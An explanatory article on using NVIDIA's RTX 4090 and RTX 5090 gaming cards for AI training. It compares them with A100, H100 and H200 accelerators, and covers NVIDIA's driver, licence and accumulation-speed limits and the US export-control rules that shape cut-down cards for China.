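# Gaming graphics cards as AI training hardware

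## What AI training asks of a graphics card

A graphics card is a circuit board with its own memory and a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. Games use that arithmetic to draw images, and training a neural network uses much the same arithmetic. Laboratories and companies in China and elsewhere now train AI models on cards that the American chip designer NVIDIA sells to gamers, which raises the question of whether limits on AI chips can exclude those cards.

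A gaming card's usefulness for AI training depends on how much of an accelerator's work it can do. Accelerators are processors sold for AI work in datacentres. The gaming cards that matter most are the RTX 4090 and its successor, the RTX 5090, and the natural comparison is with three NVIDIA accelerators, the A100, H100 and H200.

### One step of training

A language model consists mostly of large grids of numbers, called matrices. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a row of a few thousand numbers.

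Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the model layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by its weight matrices, and the last layer predicts the next token at every position. A single number, the loss, measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally, an optimiser, usually Adam or a variant of it, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

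Almost all the computation in AI training is matrix multiplication. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training of a 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090s at Tsinghua University, distinguishes three multiplications for each linear layer. One computes the layer's output, one computes the gradient for the layer's input, and one computes the gradient for its weights. Each takes about two operations per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition. Together they give the usual rule of thumb that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token.

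For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rule predicts 42 billion operations per token, close to the 43.1 billion in a detailed count. In their paper on LLMQ, a program for training on gaming cards, Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) count 39.2 billion in the linear layers, 3.3 billion in the output layer that scores the vocabulary, and 0.6 billion in attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. The weight update adds a little arithmetic per parameter once per step, however many tokens the step covers.

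GPUs suit this work because each entry in a matrix product can be computed independently, so thousands of small units can work in parallel. Recent NVIDIA chips, including gaming chips, also contain tensor cores, which NVIDIA says multiply and add whole small matrices in a single instruction.

The hard part of AI training is the amount of arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that training Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At theoretical peak speed, one RTX 4090 would need 138 years and one H100 would need 23, so training at this scale requires many chips working together.

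### Number formats and accumulation

How fast a chip computes depends on how many bits each number takes. FP32, the older standard, uses 32 bits. FP16 and BF16 both use 16, but BF16 uses more of them for the exponent, so it covers a wider range of values with fewer significant digits. FP8 uses 8. Halving the number of bits halves the data to store and move, and typically doubles the speed of the tensor cores.

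FP8 covers such a narrow range that software has to rescale numbers before converting them. Schultheis and Alistarh scale each matrix so that its largest value becomes the largest number FP8 can hold. Luo and colleagues, training Puro-2B, instead gave every group of 128 activations and every 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale, so that an extreme value reduces precision only within its own group or block. Across five model sizes, their FP8 runs ended with a loss 0.0031 to 0.0039 higher than BF16 runs, a gap they equate to wasting about 2 per cent of the computing. FP8 handled 72 per cent of the operations in their main run, while attention, the output layer and some other parts stayed in BF16.

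Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many products, and the format in which the chip holds the running total matters more for gaming cards than the format of the numbers it multiplies. FP16 carries 11 significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 2,048 in FP16 gives 2,048. Training therefore normally multiplies in 16 or 8 bits but adds in 32, a practice called FP32 accumulation. According to NVIDIA's paper on the H100's architecture, the A100 and the H100 each run as fast with FP32 accumulation as with FP16. Gaming cards are deliberately limited to half speed when they accumulate in FP32.

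Much of the confusion about these cards comes from overlooking accumulation precision. In *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) call the RTX 4090's computing capability comparable to an A100's. That is right with FP16 accumulation, where the RTX 4090 performs 330 trillion operations per second and the A100 performs 312 trillion. With FP32 accumulation, the RTX 4090 performs 165 trillion, about half the A100's rate.

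### The cards side by side

The comparison relies mainly on four quantities: operations per second (FLOP/s) at a stated precision, video memory capacity, the bandwidth between that memory and the chip, and the bandwidth between cards. The gaming figures below come from NVIDIA's 2025 paper on the RTX 5090's architecture, and the rest come from NVIDIA's A100 datasheet and its H100 and H200 product pages. TFLOP/s means trillions of operations per second.

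| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | A100 80 GB (SXM) | H100 (SXM) | H200 (SXM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, FP32 accumulation, dense (TFLOP/s) | 165.2 | 209.5 | 312 | 989.5 | 989.5 |
| FP16, FP16 accumulation, dense (TFLOP/s) | 330.3 | 419 | 312 | 989.5 | 989.5 |
| FP8, FP32 accumulation, dense (TFLOP/s) | 330.3 | 419 | no FP8 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Video memory | 24 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
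| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.01 | 1.79 | 2.04 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Link to other cards, both directions added | PCIe 4.0, 64 GB/s | PCIe 5.0, 128 GB/s | NVLink, 600 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 575 W | 400 W | 700 W | 700 W |

NVIDIA's headline figures for the H100 and H200 are twice the dense figures, because they assume that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern that the chip can skip. *Peak FLOPS* points out that the chip does no more arithmetic in that case. Ordinary training does not use such matrices. The same page also calculates the dense H100 figure from the hardware. The chip has 528 tensor cores, each performing 1,024 operations per clock cycle at 1.83 billion cycles per second, which gives 989 trillion operations per second.

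The FP8 row is the least certain. NVIDIA's original RTX 4090 specifications gave 660.6 TFLOP/s for FP8 with FP32 accumulation, but the company's later paper gives 330.3, which fits the half-speed rule. The table uses the later figure. *Puro-2B* also notes that the H200's nominal FP32 accumulation for FP8 keeps only 22 effective bits. BF16 with FP32 accumulation is the fairest single comparison, and by that measure an H100 equals about six RTX 4090s or a little under five RTX 5090s.

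Memory bandwidth looks like another weakness of the gaming cards, but for training it mostly isn't. What counts is bandwidth relative to arithmetic. Patel and Singh use the standard "roofline" model, in which a chip's speed cannot exceed the lower of two ceilings: its peak FLOP/s, or its memory bandwidth times the number of operations the task performs per byte moved. Dividing the first row of the table by the bandwidth row gives the point at which the ceilings meet. An RTX 4090 needs about 164 operations per byte to stay busy, an RTX 5090 117, an A100 153, an H200 206 and an H100 295. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in BF16 supplies up to 1,365. Large matrix products therefore keep all five chips busy, and the gaming cards are if anything better provided than the H100. (Generating text one token at a time is another matter, since the chip uses each weight it reads for very little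 arithmetic.)

### Fitting a model into memory

Capacity is a harder constraint. Luo and colleagues, in the RoundPipe paper, use the common figure of 16 bytes per parameter for training with Adam in mixed precision. The usual breakdown is 2 bytes for the BF16 weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more exact FP32 copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps of past gradients. For an 8-billion-parameter model:

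- weights: 16 GB
- gradients: 16 GB
- FP32 copy of the weights: 32 GB
- Adam's running averages: 64 GB

At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 8 billion parameters takes 128 GB of memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB, enough for 1.5 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB, enough for 2 billion. Models of those sizes would fill the cards' memory completely.

Some of the card's memory must be left free for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, because the backward pass reuses them. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one sequence of 16,000 tokens generates 68 GB of activations. Software can reduce this by keeping only each layer's input and recomputing the rest, which takes roughly a third more arithmetic.

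An H100 cannot hold the 128 GB either. Of the five cards in the table, only the H200 can, with 13 GB to spare. Splitting up a model is therefore normal on accelerators too, but gaming cards require it for much smaller models and need more pieces. Schultheis and Alistarh save 4 bytes per parameter by storing Adam's averages in BF16, and they can move much of the remaining data to the host computer's ordinary memory.

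### Three ways to split the work

Cards that split the work must exchange data, and the largest gap in the table is in the bandwidth between cards. The H100 has 900 GB/s, about 14 times the RTX 4090's 64 GB/s. How much this slows training depends on how the work is split.

This example uses a 2-billion-parameter model of Puro-2B's shape, with 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per token, trained on eight RTX 4090s. Each step covers 1,536 sequences of 4,096 tokens, as in the Tsinghua run. That is 6.3 million tokens, which take about 57 seconds of BF16 arithmetic at the cards' peak speed. The example also assumes that the PCIe links deliver their full rated 32 GB/s in each direction, which unmodified gaming cards do not achieve.

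**Data parallelism** gives each card a copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Each card runs the forward and backward passes independently, and the cards then sum their gradients once per step. In the example the gradients total 4 GB. Summing them around a ring, the usual method, requires each card to send about 7 GB, which takes 0.2 seconds of the 57-second step. With 64 times as many cards and the same batch, the arithmetic would take under a second but the exchange would still take about a quarter of a second, so the method becomes less efficient as the cluster grows. Memory is also a constraint, since a full copy at 16 bytes per parameter needs 32 GB. Software can divide the optimiser state among the cards without adding traffic, which reduces the example to 11 GB per card before activations. If the weights are divided too, the cards must fetch them again for every forward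 and backward pass. The RoundPipe paper cites an earlier measurement in which such a system, running on gaming cards, spent about 70 per cent of its training time on communication.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each matrix across the cards, so that all eight work on the same layer at once. The cards must combine their partial results before the next multiplication can start, typically twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In the example, each card would send about 5 terabytes per step, and the transfers would take more than two and a half minutes, nearly three times as long as the arithmetic. Eight H100s would also spend longer on transfers than on arithmetic, 11 seconds against 9.5, because the model is too small for this method. Wider layers help, since arithmetic grows with the square of the width and traffic only in proportion to it. For a model with Llama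 3 70B's 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, transfers would take about 40 per cent as long as the arithmetic on H100s and about 90 per cent on RTX 4090s.

**Pipeline parallelism** gives each card a stage made up of consecutive layers. A card passes its results to the next one and later receives the gradients back, so data moves between cards only at stage boundaries. A card in the middle of the example's pipeline would send about 52 GB per step, which would take 1.6 seconds. The drawback is idle time, because later cards wait for the first results and early cards wait for gradients to come back. If software cuts the batch into M smaller pieces and the pipeline has S equal stages, the idle share in a simple schedule is (S − 1)/(M + S − 1). With eight stages, that is 47 per cent for 8 pieces but 10 per cent for 64. Real stages are also unequal, because the output layer is large. Luo and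 colleagues split Puro-2B into two stages, with 18 layers in the first and only 10 in the second, which also had to compute the output layer.

Users can combine data, pipeline and tensor parallelism. On accelerators, tensor parallelism usually stays inside a server, where NVLink can carry the traffic. The Puro-2B team had no NVLink and used only data and pipeline parallelism.

### Utilisation

Waiting, copying and recomputing all keep a chip below its peak. The standard measure is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which *Puro-2B* defines as the model FLOP/s a run achieves divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s. The numerator counts only the operations the model requires, so recomputing activations keeps a chip busy without raising its MFU.

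To get a single peak to divide by in a mixed-precision run, Luo and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the formats' peaks, weighted by each format's share of operations. With 72 per cent of operations in FP8 (peak 419 TFLOP/s) and 28 per cent in BF16 (peak 209.5 TFLOP/s), an RTX 5090's effective peak is 1/(0.72/419 + 0.28/209.5), or about 327 TFLOP/s.

Utilisation percentages from different sources are comparable only if they are calculated from the same kind of peak. An RTX 4090 that sustains 100 TFLOP/s in BF16 reaches 61 per cent of its peak with FP32 accumulation, or 30 per cent of its peak with FP16 accumulation. A chip with higher utilisation can also be slower than one with lower utilisation. At 60 per cent, an RTX 4090 delivers 99 TFLOP/s in BF16, while an H100 at 40 per cent delivers 396.

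## What separates a gaming card from a datacentre accelerator

An RTX 5090 and an H100 have different silicon, memory and connections, so no buyer can turn one into the other. The RTX PRO 6000, NVIDIA's much more expensive card for professional workstations, has the same die (the silicon that does the computing) as the RTX 5090, but on paper it has 2.4 times the BF16 speed and three times the memory. NVIDIA creates most of that difference after it has designed the chip, by how it configures the die and how much memory it puts on the board. Its driver and licence further restrict gaming cards. Buyers have got round several of these limits.

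### Physical differences

The A100 and H100 use dies that NVIDIA designed for datacentres. The H200 has the same die as the H100. It has six stacks of newer memory instead of the H100's five, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 use graphics chips, AD102 and GB202 respectively, which devote part of their area to ray tracing, textures and video encoding. Language-model training uses none of these. The chips also have very little hardware for 64-bit arithmetic. GB202 has two 64-bit cores for every 128 ordinary ones, just enough for programs that contain such arithmetic to run correctly. This makes gaming cards a poor choice for much scientific simulation, but it does not affect language-model training, which does not use 64-bit arithmetic.

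Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies in the same package as the processor, while gaming cards use GDDR, graphics memory in separate chips on the circuit board around the GPU. The RTX 5090's memory interface has 512 data wires, each carrying 28 billion bits per second, which gives 1,792 GB/s. Each HBM stack has 1,024 data wires, so an H100 with five stacks has ten times as many as the RTX 5090 and reaches 3.35 TB/s at a much lower speed per wire. Workshops cannot replace a gaming card's GDDR with HBM, because the memory controllers are part of the GPU die.

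Memory capacity is easier to change. The RTX 4090 has twelve 2 GB memory chips and the RTX 5090 has sixteen, all on one face of the board. Each chip normally has its own 32-bit controller, but two chips can share one if each uses half the wires. Manufacturers mount the two chips on opposite faces of the board. This arrangement, called clamshell, doubles the capacity without changing the bandwidth.

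NVIDIA uses clamshell memory on its professional cards. The RTX 6000 Ada has an AD102 die and a memory interface as wide as the RTX 4090's, but it has 48 GB of memory. The RTX PRO 6000 reaches 96 GB by combining clamshell memory with 3 GB chips. The board therefore limits a gaming card's memory more than the die does. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites news reports of workshops in China that upgrade the memory on gaming cards and reshape the cards for datacentres.

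The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 do not support NVLink, but neither does the RTX PRO 6000, a professional card. Luo and colleagues list the same bandwidth between cards, 128 GB/s, for the RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090.

### One die in several products

NVIDIA sells the AD102 chip to gamers in the RTX 4090, to professionals in the RTX 6000 Ada, and to datacentres in the L40 and L40S. It published the full specifications of the RTX 4090 and the L40 in the same paper. The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 both use the GB202 chip. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, an independent analysis of GB202, says the RTX 5090 has a few more units disabled than the RTX PRO 6000.

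The table compares two gaming cards with their professional counterparts. The figures come from NVIDIA's paper on the RTX 5090 and NVIDIA's 2025 paper on the professional cards. All speeds are for dense matrices.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 6000 Ada | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | AD102 | AD102 | GB202 | GB202 |
| Processing units enabled | 128 | 142 | 170 | 188 |
| Clock (GHz) | 2.520 | 2.505 | 2.407 | 2.617 |
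| FP16, FP16 accumulation (TFLOP/s) | 330.3 | 364 | 419 | 503.8 |
| BF16, FP32 accumulation (TFLOP/s) | 165.2 | 364 | 209.5 | 503.8 |
| FP8, FP32 accumulation (TFLOP/s) | 330.3 | 728.5 | 419 | 1,007.6 |
| FP4, FP32 accumulation (TFLOP/s) | no FP4 | no FP4 | 1,676 | 2,015.2 |
| Video memory | 24 GB | 48 GB | 32 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,008 | 960 | 1,792 | 1,792 |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 300 W | 575 W | 600 W |

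A complete GB202 has 192 processing units, each with four tensor cores, and neither card uses all 192. Chip companies can sell dies with small manufacturing defects by switching some units off, which is a common reason one design appears in both cheaper and more expensive products.

However, disabled units explain little of the gap in BF16. The RTX PRO 6000 has 11 per cent more working units than the RTX 5090 and a 9 per cent higher clock, which would alone make it 1.2 times as fast. The remaining factor of two comes from the RTX 5090's limit on FP32 accumulation.

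NVIDIA has since released a professional card even closer to the RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* reported in September 2026 on the RTX PRO 5500, which has 84 GB of memory and a GB202 with 170 units enabled, as many as the RTX 5090. If NVIDIA lets it accumulate at full speed, as it does the RTX PRO 6000, the card would reach about 419 TFLOP/s in BF16 at the RTX 5090's clock. The two cards would then differ mainly in memory and in the factory setting for accumulation speed.

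### Half-speed accumulation

The size of the accumulation limit follows from NVIDIA's own figures. Dividing a card's peak speed by its number of tensor cores and by its clock gives the operations that each tensor core performs per cycle. In BF16 with FP32 accumulation:

- RTX 5090: 209.5 × 10¹² / (680 × 2.407 × 10⁹) = 128
- RTX PRO 6000: 503.8 × 10¹² / (752 × 2.617 × 10⁹) = 256

The RTX 5090's tensor cores also reach 256 when they multiply FP16 numbers and accumulate in FP16. The same calculation gives 128 for the RTX 4090 and 256 for the RTX 6000 Ada. It also gives 128 for the RTX 3090 and 256 for the RTX A6000, which share an older die, so NVIDIA has applied this limit for at least three generations.

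Luo and colleagues call the gaming card's tensor cores "artificially limited", and the alternative explanations are weak. Heat does not explain the limit, because NVIDIA sells a 300-watt version of the RTX PRO 6000 that reaches 438.9 TFLOP/s in BF16, about twice the RTX 5090's speed at roughly half its power. The limit doesn't save silicon either, since both cards use the same die design. It probably affects gamers very little, because games run neural networks but don't train them, and running a network tolerates more rounding error than training one.

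The limit slows AI training considerably. Without it, an RTX 5090 would be a third faster than an A100 in BF16, and an H100 would be 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090 instead of 4.7 times.

No public report describes a buyer removing the limit. Luo and colleagues changed NVIDIA's software to lift two other restrictions but still trained Puro-2B at the halved rate. A programmer can avoid the limit by accumulating in FP16 and accepting the rounding errors. That works only for FP16 and FP8 inputs, because NVIDIA lists no FP16 accumulation mode for BF16.

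The limit also does not apply to FP4, a 4-bit format that NVIDIA introduced with the RTX 5090's generation. In FP4 with FP32 accumulation, the tensor cores of the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 both perform 1,024 operations per cycle, and the professional card is only 1.2 times as fast. Training is harder to keep accurate with so few bits. But if developers move most of their training arithmetic to FP4, NVIDIA's main factory limit on gaming cards will lose most of its effect.

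### Blocks in the driver

The operating system controls a graphics card through software called a driver. On gaming cards, NVIDIA's driver blocks two kinds of direct data transfer that matter when many GPUs train one model.

One difference is support for peer-to-peer transfer, in which a GPU copies data directly into another GPU's memory over PCIe. When the driver blocks it, the sending card copies the data into the host computer's memory and the receiving card copies it from there. The extra copy roughly halves the bandwidth in one direction and adds delay.

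Schultheis and Alistarh's L40Ss could transfer data directly to one another, but their RTX 4090s could not. Both cards have the same AD102 die, so the die does not explain the difference. Luo and colleagues showed that software was responsible on the RTX 5090. With a modified version of NVIDIA's open-source driver and changes to the servers' settings, their cards exchanged data directly, and eight cards could combine their gradients almost twice as fast.

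The other blocked transfer is direct network access, which NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. It lets a network card read and write a GPU's memory without copying the data through the host's memory, so it matters once training uses several servers. Luo and colleagues found that a small change to another part of the driver enabled it on the RTX 5090, and three servers could then combine gradients more than twice as fast.

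With the blocks lifted, the cards still have to use PCIe, which is far slower than NVLink. Luo and colleagues warn that direct transfer can be slower than copying through host memory, because some processors handle traffic between PCIe devices poorly.

Users can also leave the driver unmodified and design their software around it, as Schultheis and Alistarh did in LLMQ. Data between gaming cards has to pass through host memory anyway, so their program can store a copy of the weights there. Each card then reads the weights from the host when needed, so the other cards don't have to resend them. The Puro-2B recipe also runs on NVIDIA's standard driver, with slower communication. The blocks therefore make a cluster of gaming cards less efficient, but they do not prevent anyone from building one.

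### The driver licence

NVIDIA's remaining restriction is in its driver licence. Under the version dated 25 February 2025, software for GeForce cards, NVIDIA's gaming brand, "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". NVIDIA also limits the software to cards the user owns and forbids users to rent it out or use it to provide commercial hosting.

The datacentre clause is older than the current AI boom. *Nvidia Curbs Data Center GPU Use* (CryptoNewz, January 2018) reported that NVIDIA had added it, with an exception for cryptocurrency mining. An older, undated NVIDIA licence contains the exception, but the 2025 version does not.

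The clause has obvious weaknesses:

- It covers the software and not the card. NVIDIA's older licence says outright that it does not cover the sale of the hardware. A buyer can own a thousand gaming cards without accepting any licence, although using them normally requires NVIDIA's driver.
- Neither version defines a datacentre. A warehouse of servers clearly is one, but a university's machine room or a rack in an office is harder to classify. The 2025 licence expressly lets universities give their students and staff access to the software over a secure network.
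- The penalty is modest. A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically and must delete the software. Disputes go to arbitration in California, which would be an awkward way to pursue a small company in China.

The rules on modified drivers are less clear. NVIDIA's licence lets users modify the parts of the driver supplied as source code, but not the parts supplied only in binary form. Luo and colleagues enabled peer-to-peer transfer by changing open-source code, and direct network access by changing a binary file. They withheld the details of the binary change, citing the licence. But the licence also forbids users to circumvent "any technical limitation" in the software, which might cover the open-source change as well.

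The clause seems to affect the rental market more than private use. Luo and colleagues say that NVIDIA's terms have kept the RTX 5090 from being widely available for public rental, although some private providers confirmed prices close to the researchers' estimate. The older RTX 4090 is easier to find, and Vast.ai, an online marketplace for renting GPUs, advertises it on its page *RTX 4090*. A large cloud company that also needs NVIDIA's accelerators has good reason to respect the licence, much more than a laboratory with its own servers does.

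### Why NVIDIA keeps the products apart

NVIDIA has a commercial reason to maintain these differences, since it earns more when companies buy the more expensive product. Schultheis and Alistarh put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 and an RTX 4090 at about $2,000. The H100 thus costs 15 times as much for 6 times the BF16 speed, so the gaming card offers 2.5 times as much BF16 arithmetic per dollar. If gaming cards also had full-speed accumulation, more memory and direct transfers, many customers would have little reason to pay for a professional card. NVIDIA cannot raise the price of gaming cards to match, because most gamers would not pay it.

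IAPS also argued in 2024 that GPU makers have an incentive to make gaming cards less useful for large AI workloads. It observed that accelerators were improving faster than gaming cards, and expected accelerators to train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035.

On paper, the gap has widened faster than that. In BF16 with FP32 accumulation, the A100 was 4.4 times as fast as the RTX 3090, and the H100 was 6 times as fast as the RTX 4090. The B200, the accelerator from the RTX 5090's generation, reaches about 2,250 TFLOP/s, nearly 11 times the RTX 5090's speed. (These are peak speeds, so they do not test IAPS's estimate of training speed directly.)

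The latest increase in the computing speed gap comes more from packaging than from better silicon. A B200 contains two large dies, each about 5.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090, which is slightly less than the H100's lead over the RTX 4090. The ratio in communication speed is still about 14, because NVLink on the B200 and PCIe on the RTX 5090 are both twice as fast as in the previous generation.

IAPS also warned that the trend could reverse if gaming cards became the only way for GPU makers to earn money from China's AI market. NVIDIA has so far kept the half-speed limit on its gaming cards and instead made a professional card for China, the RTX PRO 6000D. According to Tom's Hardware, the card is sold only in China and has 84 GB of memory, more than two and a half times as much as an RTX 5090.

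## Where export law draws the line around gaming cards

NVIDIA makes separate cards for China because US law restricts exports of its fastest chips. The restrictions cover the standard RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 but not slower gaming cards. Whether a chip is restricted depends mainly on a score that exporters calculate for it and on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed it for datacentres. NVIDIA has released three cut-down gaming cards to stay within the limits, and all three remain useful for AI training.

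### The 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first US limits on AI chips for China. The bureau, known as BIS, is the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules. From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, adding both directions and leaving out memory.
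- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The A100 only just met both thresholds. Its NVLink connection runs at 600 GB/s, and its performance score is 4,992 (312 teraflops × 16 bits). The RTX 4090, which NVIDIA launched in the same month as the rule, has a higher score, but its PCIe link carries only 64 GB/s, about a tenth of the limit. Exporters could therefore ship it to China without a licence.

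The condition on links made technical sense because slow links make it harder to train one model on many chips. But NVIDIA easily designed around it by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower NVLink and the same speed in the arithmetic that AI training uses.

### The 2023 rule

BIS dropped the condition on links a year later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, a chip's status depends on three things:

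- **Total processing performance (TPP)** is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers.
- **Performance density** is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres.
- **The intended market** is datacentres if the chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

For exports to China, the three combine as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Chips designed or marketed for datacentres | Other chips, including gaming cards |
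|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence | Licence, or notice to BIS under an exception |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence | Free |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Licence, or notice to BIS under an exception | Free |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 3.2 | Licence, or notice to BIS under an exception | Free |

BIS normally refuses licences for China. It normally grants them for the many other countries the rule covers, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, unless the buyer's ultimate parent company is Chinese.

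Performance density matters only for datacentre chips, so a gaming card that scores below 4,800 is exempt from the controls whatever its density. BIS said it did not want the rule to catch more and more non-datacentre chips as they got faster. But it justified the lower thresholds for datacentre chips by saying a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could train large AI systems on such chips. That reasoning applies just as well to a gaming card that scores 4,700.

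The exception for faster gaming cards is called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter with a written purchase order from China must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the sale, and they can refuse it. The exporter cannot use the exception for military buyers. The exception requires no notice for sales to countries such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia.

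NVIDIA could in principle have used this exception to keep selling the RTX 4090 in China, but it made a slower card instead. That was probably safer, since shops can sell an exempt card like any other product, while BIS could refuse any new order for the RTX 4090.

In a filing to the US securities regulator on 17 October 2023, NVIDIA (2023) listed the RTX 4090 among the products that would need a licence, along with the L40 and L40S, which use the same die. On 23 October, the US government told NVIDIA that the requirement would take effect immediately for some products, instead of in November. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), these were datacentre products with a TPP of at least 4,800, such as the L40S. The RTX 4090 was not included because it was not marketed for datacentres, so its sellers had more than three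 extra weeks before the requirement applied.

### "Designed or marketed" for datacentres

This test concerns the manufacturer's conduct, so exempt gaming cards stay exempt even if a company in China fills a datacentre with them. The datacentre clause in NVIDIA's driver licence helps NVIDIA argue that it does not market the cards for datacentre use.

The test makes a large difference for fast gaming chips. The RTX 4090 D, the slower version that NVIDIA made for China, has a TPP of about 4,700 and a die of about 609 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of about 7.7, well above the 5.92 limit. If NVIDIA marketed the same card for datacentres, exporters would need a licence to send it to China and could not use the exception.

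BIS scores each chip separately, so a buyer can import any number of exempt cards without changing their status. Video memory does not affect the score either, so a workshop that doubles a card's memory makes it much more useful for training without changing its TPP. BIS separately controls the supply of chips for supercomputers in China, and that control depends on the whole machine. An exporter who knows that a buyer is building a large enough cluster may therefore need a licence even for exempt cards.

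### Working out the score

BIS defines TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS equals the ordinary speed on a datasheet. Exporters use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims for dense matrices, at whichever bit length gives the highest TPP.

NVIDIA's original specifications for the RTX 4090 give 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The RTX 5090 performs 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Their scores are:

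- RTX 4090: 660.6 × 8 = 5,285
- RTX 5090: 1,676 × 4 = 6,704

The RTX 4090 exceeds the export-control threshold by 10 per cent and the RTX 5090 exceeds it by 40 per cent. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 "AI TOPS", but that figure assumes matrices in which half the values are zeros, so the export calculation uses half of it.

The RTX 4090's score overstates the card's value for training, because it reaches 660.6 trillion operations per second only with 16-bit accumulation. The next table compares the legal score with the score the same formula would give for BF16 with FP32 accumulation.

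| | Highest rate (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Score for BF16 with FP32 accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 2,643 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 at 4 bits | 6,704 | 3,352 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 2,015.2 at 4 bits | 8,061 | 8,061 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 15,832 |

The RTX 4090 has a higher TPP than the A100 but trains at about half the A100's speed. If BIS used the last column, both gaming cards would fall below 4,800 and exporters could ship them freely.

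The discrepancy comes from how BIS defines bit length. The 2023 rule uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, so the precision of the running total has no effect. The 2022 rule used the longest input or output. A literal reading of that rule would have doubled the score of a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds them up in 32 bits. Companies told BIS that they could calculate the score in several ways, and BIS agreed that the definition needed revision.

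There is still a reasonable case for using the highest rate. That rate is useful for running finished models, and counting it makes the score harder to manipulate. If NVIDIA could lower a card's TPP by slowing one kind of arithmetic, and a buyer later restored the speed, BIS would have exempted a card it meant to control.

The RTX 5090's score is also less misleading than the RTX 4090's, because the half-speed limit does not apply to 4-bit arithmetic. The score will become even more accurate if developers learn to train mostly in 4 bits.

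### Three cards for China

NVIDIA's cut-down cards follow the limits closely. The table gives each card's TPP as calculated from its published specifications.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 D | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 D | RTX 5090 D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores | 512 | 456 | 680 | 680 | 680 |
| TPP | 5,285 | 4,707 | 6,704 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Video memory | 24 GB | 24 GB | 32 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB |
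| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,008 | 1,008 | 1,792 | 1,792 | 1,344 |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 425 W | 575 W | 575 W | 575 W |

NVIDIA disabled more of the chip for the RTX 4090 D. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* reports that the card has 11 per cent fewer tensor cores than the RTX 4090, with the same clock speed and memory. Its TPP is therefore 2 per cent below the export threshold. The card should also be 11 per cent slower in training, at about 147 TFLOP/s in BF16 with FP32 accumulation.

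After BIS clarified its export rules in spring 2024, Tom's Hardware predicted that NVIDIA would have to discontinue the RTX 4090D, but later corrected its headline to *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*.

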